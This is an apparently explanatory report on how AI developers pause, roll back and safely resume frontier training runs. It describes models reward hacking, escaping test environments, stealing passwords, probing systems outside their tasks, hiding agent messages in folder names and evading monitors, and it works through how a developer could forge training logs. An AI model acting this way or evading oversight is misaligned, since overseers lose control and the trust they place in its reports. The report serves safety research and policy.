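| OpenAI | Research jobs that ran code or used tools with possible internet access | Hugging Face break-in | Job by job, under new controls |
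| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, with smaller runs first |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Stricter requirements for the training environment | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Possible Critical ability, announced 7 August | As each job moved to a secure environment |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Security and alignment work | After several weeks |
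| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | 1 October, with no live internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Time to improve security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic's last pause is the only one in the table that began before the model had any weights. In most of the other cases, the developer paused after a model had done something it should not have.

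### Safety cases for training

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to decide whether to resume training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which other industries with dangerous technology have long used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe such a case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an argument about safety "in a given context".

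The context is essential. A safety case for a restart can't simply claim that a model is safe. It has to refer to a particular model, the tools and tasks it will have, and a certain amount of further training. For the imaginary model, the main claim might be that training from checkpoint 40 to checkpoint 42 in a closed environment is acceptably safe. The developer would then have to support several smaller claims, each of which has a typical weakness:

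| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to exceed its limits | Honeypots and replays of past failures | The model may recognise a test, or change with further training |
| It can't get out if it tries | Attacks on the environment by the strongest available models | Undiscovered flaws may remain |
| Staff will learn of an attempt in time | Planted violations and measured alert times | The model may conceal what it is doing |
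| The run will stop on command | Regular drills | A copy may be running outside the system |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Security tests and access logs | Insiders have legitimate access |

Putting numbers to such claims shows how they depend on each other. The number of escapes during a run that nobody notices is roughly:

attempts at tasks × share in which the model tries to get out × share of those that succeed × share of successes that the monitor misses

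Suppose a run involves 10 million attempts at tasks. The model tries to escape in one of every 1,000 attempts, one in 100 of those tries succeeds, and the monitor misses one in ten of the successful escapes. The developer should expect about ten unnoticed escapes, even though each of these rates sounds reassuring. To reduce that to one unnoticed escape per hundred such runs, the developer would have to make the product of the three rates a thousand times smaller.

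The calculation is also too optimistic if the safeguards fail together. A model that can find an unknown flaw may also be good at hiding. In OpenAI's test of covert sandbagging, one monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's errors. If the monitor in this example did as badly, the expected number of unnoticed escapes would rise from ten to about 89. A safety case should therefore include tests in which a model tries to break out and avoid detection at the same time. In its September exercise, OpenAI did at least part of this by looking for routes that agents could use without alerting its monitors.

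The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical side of OpenAI's guidelines, which are more practical than mathematical. Under them, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and hold back the run if this happens too often. The automatic graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well but misleads the monitors. Developers should also attack their own training environments using checkpoints from the latest runs, after checking that this is safe, and store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

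Other guidelines call for several senior leaders to review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT Home's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The leaders responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes make approval harder because one doubtful reviewer can stop the run, but they help less if all the reviewers depend on the same chief executive and share the same deadline.

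If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This improves on the August rule, which relied on staff to respond and then stop the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for other models. Otherwise that output could continue to influence other training even after they repair the model and restart the run.

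The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by employees or customers. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

By 23 October, OpenAI had nonetheless made large-scale attacks on its own environment part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. The Insider reports that under Control Room, the central off switch that OpenAI described in November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room. If Control Room fails or comes under attack, research on the most advanced models stops until it is working again. The monitor can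 also order a stop without human approval.

These are real improvements, since software now enforces a decision to stop. But approval still depends on human judgement, and OpenAI's caveat suggests that some of the documents it approves will fall short of a full safety case. If the company never rejects a safety case, or only asks for small changes, the requirement is probably not restraining it much.

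thezvi thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would put it miles ahead of the present state of affairs if the company fully carried them out. But he doubts that they would add up to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants a developer to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This would have changed the rating of the shutdown command that timed out. It would also give a developer much earlier warning, because failed attempts are likely to come before successful ones.

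### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI chose the conditions for each of its restarts, tested whether it had met them, and approved the result. It also published much of the evidence only after restarting. It released the honeypot results four days after the large run restarted, and the account of the September repairs 22 days after training resumed.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its RL "*must* occur" and then tries to minimise the number of incidents. He would require a guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems, and he considers the difficulty of giving one the developer's problem. thezvi is more lenient and would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but he considers potentially catastrophic damage a very different matter. Under Heelan's rule, OpenAI could hardly have resumed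 on 1 October, since its own tests had just found so many ways out and could not rule out others.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to study one part of its safeguards, its internal monitoring. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October. They also found that agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could in principle get around their restrictions and do anything their user was allowed to do.

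CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that researchers estimated only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If violations are spread evenly across all traffic, even a monitor that catches 90% of those in eligible traffic would catch only 68% to 85% of the total. A model that can tell which traffic is unmonitored could evade detection much more often.

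OpenAI replied that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings had helped it strengthen the system while expanding it. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review describes the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so it doesn't show whether the system was adequate when the large run restarted on 28 August, and the public has only OpenAI's word that it was.

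The terms of the visit favoured the company. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not disclose on their own what it had removed. They expect future reviews to be more transparent. AI companies can reasonably worry that an evaluator who knows their methods could take them to a rival. That justifies keeping technical details secret, but a simple statement on whether the repairs worked would reveal very little.

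A developer could therefore invite the same outsiders back before restarting, give them the list of repairs, and let them try to defeat each one. The METR and Redwood visit took three weeks, about twice as long as the September pause, but a check limited to the repairs should be quicker. It would be a small burden compared with another break-in. The check would be much more useful if the outsiders could publish a negative verdict without the company's approval.

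Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could set common conditions for restarting a run, although its founders would be the companies that have to meet them. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has safeguards that a third party has approved. thezvi is unsure whether the lawsuit has merit, and some commentators expect it to fail on free-speech grounds. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

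## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer that can't make a restart safe enough may return to a checkpoint from before the run crossed the threshold and train from there. The published accounts of the 2026 pauses describe no rollback, so the evidence comes from experiments and restarts that developers made for other reasons.

### What a rollback restores

Restoring a full checkpoint recovers the whole training state, so training can continue almost as if the later part of the run had never happened. The developer loses everything the model has learned since that checkpoint, including useful skills and any safe behaviour it was trained in.

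Rolling back restores only the model, while the servers, stored data and software tools around it stay as the later checkpoints left them. In July 2026, OpenAI did the opposite when it cleaned up the software around a model but kept the model itself. Its agents had been using Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, as a shared message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, staff brought a rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July, without the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the model while the message board existed, and on 8 July the agents built a new one by writing messages into folder names.

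A developer therefore has to restore both. In the same incident, an agent replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the replacement. If nobody had removed the replacement, a model that OpenAI had rolled back to a harmless checkpoint could still have received it.

### Choosing the point of return

The latest checkpoint that passed its tests, which is the obvious one to roll back to, may be much closer to the threshold than its score suggests. Suppose the imaginary trillion-parameter model took 80 days to reach checkpoint 40, or two days per checkpoint. The threshold is success on 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer tests four checkpoints, then trains a copy of each further on similar tasks, as someone who stole the model might, and tests the copies. In this example, the extra training raises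 every score by 15 points.

| Checkpoint | Ordinary test | After extra training | Training lost by returning to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (number 10) | 28% | 43% | 60 days |
| B (number 20) | 34% | 49% | 40 days |
| C (number 30) | 41% | 56% | 20 days |
| D (number 40) | 55% | 70% | None |

C scored nine points below the 50% threshold on the ordinary test, but a little extra training takes it over. Only A and B stay below the threshold. If the developer also wants a 5-point safety margin, the limit becomes 45% and only A is left.

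The margin allows for chance in the test results. With 200 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval around A's 43% runs from 36% to just under 50%, so the developer can only just rule out a crossing. The interval around B's 49% runs from 42% to 56%. With only 100 tasks, A's interval would reach 53%, and none of the four checkpoints would qualify.

The developer has to measure the effect of extra training on each checkpoint, because one may gain more from it than another. It also has to secure the copies it trains, along with checkpoints B to D.

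Rolling back to A gains little time. If the developer continues with the same recipe and the scores rise as before, in a straight line between the tested checkpoints, the model's score after extra training will pass the 45% limit within a week and the 50% threshold after about 23 days. Giving up 60 days of work for this delay is worthwhile only if the developer also changes the recipe or improves the safeguards.

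### Abilities that tests don't show

An earlier checkpoint can contain the knowledge needed for something it doesn't yet do. The clearest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing three ways to cheat on programming tasks. The models learned about the tricks, but most cheated no more often than before unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

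The researchers then began RL on tasks where the tricks worked, without mentioning them in the prompts. Both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A test of behaviour just before RL would have given little warning of this difference.

In a separate experiment, where the prompts described the tricks, one Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped. The researchers also saw models forget how to cheat and learn it again. A checkpoint saved between the forgetting and the relearning might show no cheating, but it would be a poor one to return to.

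The same thing can happen with abilities far more serious than cheating on programming tasks, such as breaking into a hardened system, because pretraining supplies knowledge that later training teaches the model to use. The worked example therefore relies on the scores after extra training.

A cheaper approach would be to look for very rare signs of cheating early in the run. The research group EleutherAI has studied whether a model's tiny early probability of cheating predicts whether it will learn to cheat later. If that probability were far smaller than one divided by the total number of attempts, the developer could conclude that the run was very unlikely to produce a cheating model. But EleutherAI notes that such small probabilities are hard to estimate because a model can write the same cheat in many ways.

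### Gradual and sudden gains

A developer can more easily find a safe checkpoint to return to if dangerous abilities grow gradually, but test scores can make steady growth look sudden. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, a modest improvement on each step takes the model from well below it to well above it.

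Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear abruptly. That year, a team led by Google reported that some seemed to as models grew larger. A Stanford team replied in 2023 that many of these jumps disappeared when answers were given partial credit. Both teams mainly compared models of different sizes, so their results apply only indirectly to the checkpoints of one run.

Developers should therefore score the separate steps of an attack as well as the whole. In the example, they would see the success rate per step rise from 90% to 95% before the overall score passed the threshold. This won't catch every jump, because a model that can do 19 of the steps but lacks one essential skill may go from complete failure to frequent success as soon as it learns that skill. Developers also can't locate the change more precisely than the interval between two checkpoints.

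### When the problem is behaviour

A rollback is more likely to correct bad behaviour than to keep a model's abilities limited. The developer usually wants those abilities for legitimate uses, so nearly any useful training recipe will bring them back. Bad behaviour often comes from particular flawed tasks. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on those tasks, repair or remove them, and resume training.

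OpenAI found behaviour of this kind when it used automated monitors to review a training run that contributed to the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The model probed systems outside its task increasingly often during the part of the run that OpenAI examined. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. Rewards like this make further probing more likely.

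The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A developer that counted only the total would have seen no reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds by severity for intervening during RL. The possible responses are immediate containment, correction during training and correction before the next run. Correction during training could include a rollback, but OpenAI does not mention one.

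OpenAI's records show that these habits grew, but an experiment can better establish the cause. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes worse in other ways. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through artificial documents, and then trained it with RL on programming tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming tasks.

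Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this design with publicly available models and got weaker results. The four Olmo runs that learned to cheat from documents alone had average misbehaviour rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across six tests. Much of this came from one test, in which the models could frame a colleague and did so in 15% to 65% of cases, depending on the run. The researchers describe the cheating as consistent and the wider misbehaviour as inconsistent.

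A later Anthropic experiment used a much more capable model and was closer to a real training run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 of the company's own RL environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

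Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. An Opus model that it had trained to cheat attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while eight of its production models never did. A developer that found such a fault in a real training run could return to the starting checkpoint and retrain without the flawed environments. But Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests hardly reveal the fault, because the model behaves well when there is no grader to satisfy. Each checkpoint therefore needs tests that offer a clear reward for cheating.

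Other faults become less common as training continues. Anthropic studied biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop. For example, the model may insist that a real website is part of a simulation. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, an early RL checkpoint of Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 in tests designed to provoke this behaviour. Checkpoints from the middle and end of RL averaged 1.9 and 1.7. Rolling back to the early checkpoint would have brought back much of the problem.

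Anthropic also could not find a definitive cause for the severe form of biased reasoning it had seen in Claude Mythos 5. Milder forms occurred during that model's RL, but they became less frequent as the run went on. A developer in this position doesn't know which stretch of training to undo. Before rolling back because of a behaviour, a developer should measure it at several checkpoints, and roll back only if the behaviour grew worse.

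### Precedents

Engineers have long rolled back training runs for technical reasons. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced in 2022, the training error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the jump did not recur at that point. The skipped batches were not faulty in themselves, since they caused no jump when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint.

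PaLM shows that rolling back a very large run is technically routine and may require only a small change to the training that follows. But Google's engineers could see each jump in loss almost immediately, while a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after thousands of further steps. The ability is also a product of the training as a whole, not an accident like the jumps, so skipping a few hundred batches is unlikely to prevent it.

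OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is a precedent for rolling back a model because of its behaviour. After the update of 25 April 2025, the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and could reinforce their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It could act quickly because that version had already been in public use and engineers only had to change which model the service ran.

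The case involved a released model, and OpenAI did not need to resume training from an earlier state. Many users had noticed the problem within days. Far fewer people watch a model in training, and a developer that rolls one back gets an unfinished checkpoint that the public has never used. The episode is good evidence that companies should keep a working earlier version available, but it offers little guidance on how to handle a threshold crossing.

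### How the later model can influence the earlier one

Developers use models to write training data, grade other models' work and write software for the training system. If checkpoint D did any of this before the rollback, some of its abilities or habits may reappear in the model that continues from A. For example, a model that trains on D's worked solutions learns to solve similar problems. Habits and preferences can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

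Cloud and colleagues first described the effect. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any explicit references to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student acquired the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this depends on how closely the two models are related. In the table, a preference counts as passed on if the student was more likely to name the animal than any comparison model that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

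| Teacher and student | Runs in which the preference passed on | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and the order of their early data, so D may be an unusually effective teacher for A. Tang and colleagues also found that some pretraining checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, while others were the reverse, so a developer can't assume that all its checkpoints are equally exposed.

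Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must have the same starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer without them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The dispute about starting weights hardly matters for a rollback, where they are the same anyway. A more serious reservation is that the models in the table have only 160 million parameters, though Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in much larger models, including GPT-4o.

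Filtering the later model's text is not a dependable solution. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins passed from teacher to student through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, raising the student's preference by 19.1 points. When the text contradicted the preference, the gain was still 18.1 points. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing prevention methods require the developer to know which trait is being passed on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so even a developer that knows the teacher's trait can test for the wrong one.

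A developer also cannot count on the trait fading after a few generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that had reached the first student weakened slowly in later generations but did not disappear.

The safest course is to leave everything the later checkpoints produced out of the new run. This is possible only if the developer recorded which model wrote each piece of data, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests such records as a possible safeguard. OpenAI is strengthening its filters for model-written data and plans to run alignment tests even on models it uses only as teachers. The developer should also replace any grader based on a later checkpoint, since the grader's scores determine which behaviour training rewards. Engineers should review any code the later checkpoints wrote before using it in the new run.

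Text about the later model may also affect the rolled-back model if it is included in the training data. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat without demonstrating it. The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents. The researchers call these results preliminary, but they give a developer reason to check incident reports and news articles before adding them to a rolled-back model's training data.

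### Proving which checkpoint a run continued from

An outside body may want to confirm that the developer went back to A rather than continuing from D. If the developer gives that body a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, the developer can later prove that A existed before the crossing, but not that the new run started from A.

For this, the outside body needs a log of the training. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed one so that a company could prove it had done the computation behind a model. The company saves checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the data and settings it used between them. A verifier picks an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The interval passes if:

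distance(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ δ

Here θᵢ stands for the weights at one saved checkpoint, xᵢ for the data that came next, and g for the training procedure. The next checkpoint in the log is θᵢ₊₁, and δ is the largest difference the verifier will accept. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes that the verifier could be a regulator.

Chips introduce tiny random variations, so even an honest repetition won't match exactly, and the verifier has to accept some difference. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the accepted difference, δ, should be larger than the error from these variations but far smaller than the distance between two complete runs with different random choices.

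Shavit, whose scheme for monitoring chips builds on such logs, considers repeating a whole run unworkable because it would take as much computation as the original training, and random variations would gradually make the two runs diverge. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed checking only some parts of the run, which the verifier chooses afterwards. This also means the company doesn't have to reveal all its data. In the worked example, repeating one interval takes a fortieth of the computation the developer used to reach checkpoint 40.

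Random checks are weak evidence of a rollback, however, because the developer has to hide only one switch from A to D. If the new run has 30 intervals and inspectors repeat three at random, they will miss the switch nine times out of ten. Inspectors should always repeat the first interval after A. They should also measure the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no training, and repeat any interval where the distance is unusually large.

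A dishonest developer could spread the switch over many small steps. Suppose an honest repetition is off by at most 1 unit of distance, two separate runs end up 100 units apart, and δ is 5. The developer has secretly trained a model from D that lies 100 units from A. The developer invents checkpoints 4 units apart on a straight line between the two, and claims a learning rate so low that real training would barely move the weights. When inspectors repeat any of these 25 intervals, the result lies within 5 units of the next checkpoint and passes.

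Inspectors can block this trick by requiring the developer to register its learning rate, data order and checkpoint interval before the new run begins. But errors within a tolerance of 5 units per interval could in principle add up to 100 units over 20 intervals. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* argues that forging a log can take much less computation than honest training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance, so a log that passes shows a plausible history, but perhaps not the only one.

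Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed stronger checks in 2023. With one of them, a verifier can test whether the log lists the real data, because a model briefly makes smaller errors on data it has just trained on than on comparable data. In their experiments, the checks caught every forgery method then known from research on proof-of-learning, but a developer of advanced models would have more resources and a stronger motive to find new ones.

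Even with a completely accurate log, a developer can get around a rollback by starting a run from A and then training it on thousands of solutions that D wrote. The log would contain those texts but not identify D as their author. The developer should therefore record the source of all model-written data, and inspectors should compare those records with D's access log, which will show whether anyone ran D after the rollback.

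## Changing the training recipe

A rollback gains little unless the developer also changes the training recipe. The method determines how much finished work the developer loses. Filtering the pretraining data means starting again from random weights, while unlearning works on the existing checkpoint. But the methods that preserve the most work are also the easiest to undo for someone who steals the model.

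### Filtering the pretraining data

A model learns many specialist facts from a small share of its pretraining text. If the developer removes that text and trains a new model on the rest, the new model never learns most of those facts. For the imaginary trillion-parameter model, the developer would lose all 80 days of training, 20 more than by returning to checkpoint 10. The developer would still have to freeze or delete the old checkpoints.

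O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless related knowledge as a stand-in. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents.
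2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain unwanted content. The filter removes those above a set score.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents, because they would rather lose harmless text than keep dangerous text.

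The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The model trained on unfiltered data got about half the questions right on WMDP-Bio, a public test with four answer choices per question. On a harder version, in which a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

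The main advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards only after pretraining. But the attack was small, at about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and took roughly 17 hours on two chips. The researchers concede that a thief who can do this much could easily do more. They think good training text may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

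A more basic weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about weapons-related biology when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract. An agent that can search the internet could find such texts by itself. O'Brien has written separately that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing information.

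Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model of "medium" size from scratch. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33%:

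(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model with enough knowledge to cross a threshold. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in science, general knowledge, code or prose at the filter setting they chose. They did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge, leaving that to future work.

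They also found that a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six at sorting artificial examples, but when they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without filtering. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, which takes little compute only if the model is small.

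Every filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology classifier that catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If the pretraining data contained a million hazardous documents, this classifier would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million harmless ones. Removing only the dangerous words or passages can preserve more of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens removes as much unwanted ability as filtering whole documents, with less damage to wanted abilities.

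### Confining an ability to removable parts

A developer can also use gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from dangerous material to a part of the network that the developer can later remove. It has to be in place before the model first sees the material, so a developer whose run has already crossed a threshold can only use it to make the next run easier to correct.

Training changes each weight according to its gradient. If a program sets a weight's gradient to zero for a certain text, that weight learns nothing from it. The version that Shilov and colleagues developed works like this:

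1. Before training, the developer reserves some of the neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, the program sets the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
3. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
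4. Text without a clear label trains the whole model in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Some of the unlabelled text in step 4 will be dangerous, but once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also takes in much of what the model learns from that text. Shilov and colleagues saw this in small models, and found that less of the dangerous material leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

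The paper's most realistic test of gradient routing used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Gradient routing removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same level of general knowledge, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each subject to every layer of the network. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Because each module can be switched on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A company could give the virology module to a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else.

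Roland and colleagues measured removal by calculating what fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same error on the subject. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing, and lower scores mean that more is gone. When they labelled only half of the training text, GRAM averaged 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. When they labelled all of it, the two methods scored about the same. Much of an ordinary model's progress on virology papers comes from learning English and general science, so part of the 0.60 reflects general knowledge rather than knowledge of the removed subjects.

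GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained the largest ones only once. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out tasks. They do not know whether later training, including RL, would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

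A checkpoint that contains all the modules is as dangerous as an ordinary model if stolen, because the thief can switch every module on. To benefit from the design during a freeze, the developer would have to remove the dangerous modules from every stored checkpoint, then delete those modules or keep them elsewhere under tighter security.

### Unlearning in an existing checkpoint

Unlearning costs the least finished training, because the developer starts from the checkpoint that crossed the threshold and trains it a little further to suppress the dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods in earlier comparisons, works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. O'Brien and colleagues describe an objective with two parts, which can be written as:

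loss = a × ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ + b × max(0, cos(h(y), h₀(y)))

Here x is ordinary text, y is dangerous text, h₀ is the original model's activations, and h is the activations of the model in training. The first part grows if the model begins to process ordinary text differently. The second part measures how closely the new activations for dangerous text resemble the old ones. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and falls to 0 once they are at right angles. The developer chooses a and b to balance the two aims, and training lowers the total.

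The second part only requires the model to process dangerous text differently, so the information can remain in the weights. In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test for whether unlearned information is still there. They took models that had unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining had not included the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

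Later experiments support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer could undo it by accident. Roland and colleagues tried MaxEnt, a method that makes a model's predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible. It seemed to work well, but retraining the model on about half a million tokens mostly reversed it.

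Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text their Wikipedia models needed to become as good at biology as a model that had learned it normally. They compared gradient routing with filtering and with RMU, an established unlearning method.

| Method | Where the developer has to start | Biology text needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | The existing checkpoint | 13 million tokens |
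| Filtering out biology articles | Random weights | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | Random weights | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | Random weights, with a reserved part | 92 million tokens |

Restoring the ability took about seven times as much text after gradient routing as after unlearning. The models were very small by current standards, but the difference is large and is consistent with the other experiments.

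In 2025, Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning last. They first applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new model on its outputs (distillation). The new model learned to behave like the old one, including its apparent ignorance, but did not inherit the knowledge hidden in the old one's weights. To save computing power, they also tried starting the new model as a copy of the old one with random noise added to the weights. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computing power.

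This showed that durable removal is possible without filtering all the pretraining data, but that it takes a lot of compute. If the same ratio held for the imaginary model, distillation would take the equivalent of 48 to 64 days of its original training. A developer that wants to announce a quick fix may therefore be tempted to stop after the first stage, which takes little compute but which retraining can undo. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tested models of at most 500 million parameters, with attacks of up to 500 training steps.

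### Changing the tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning

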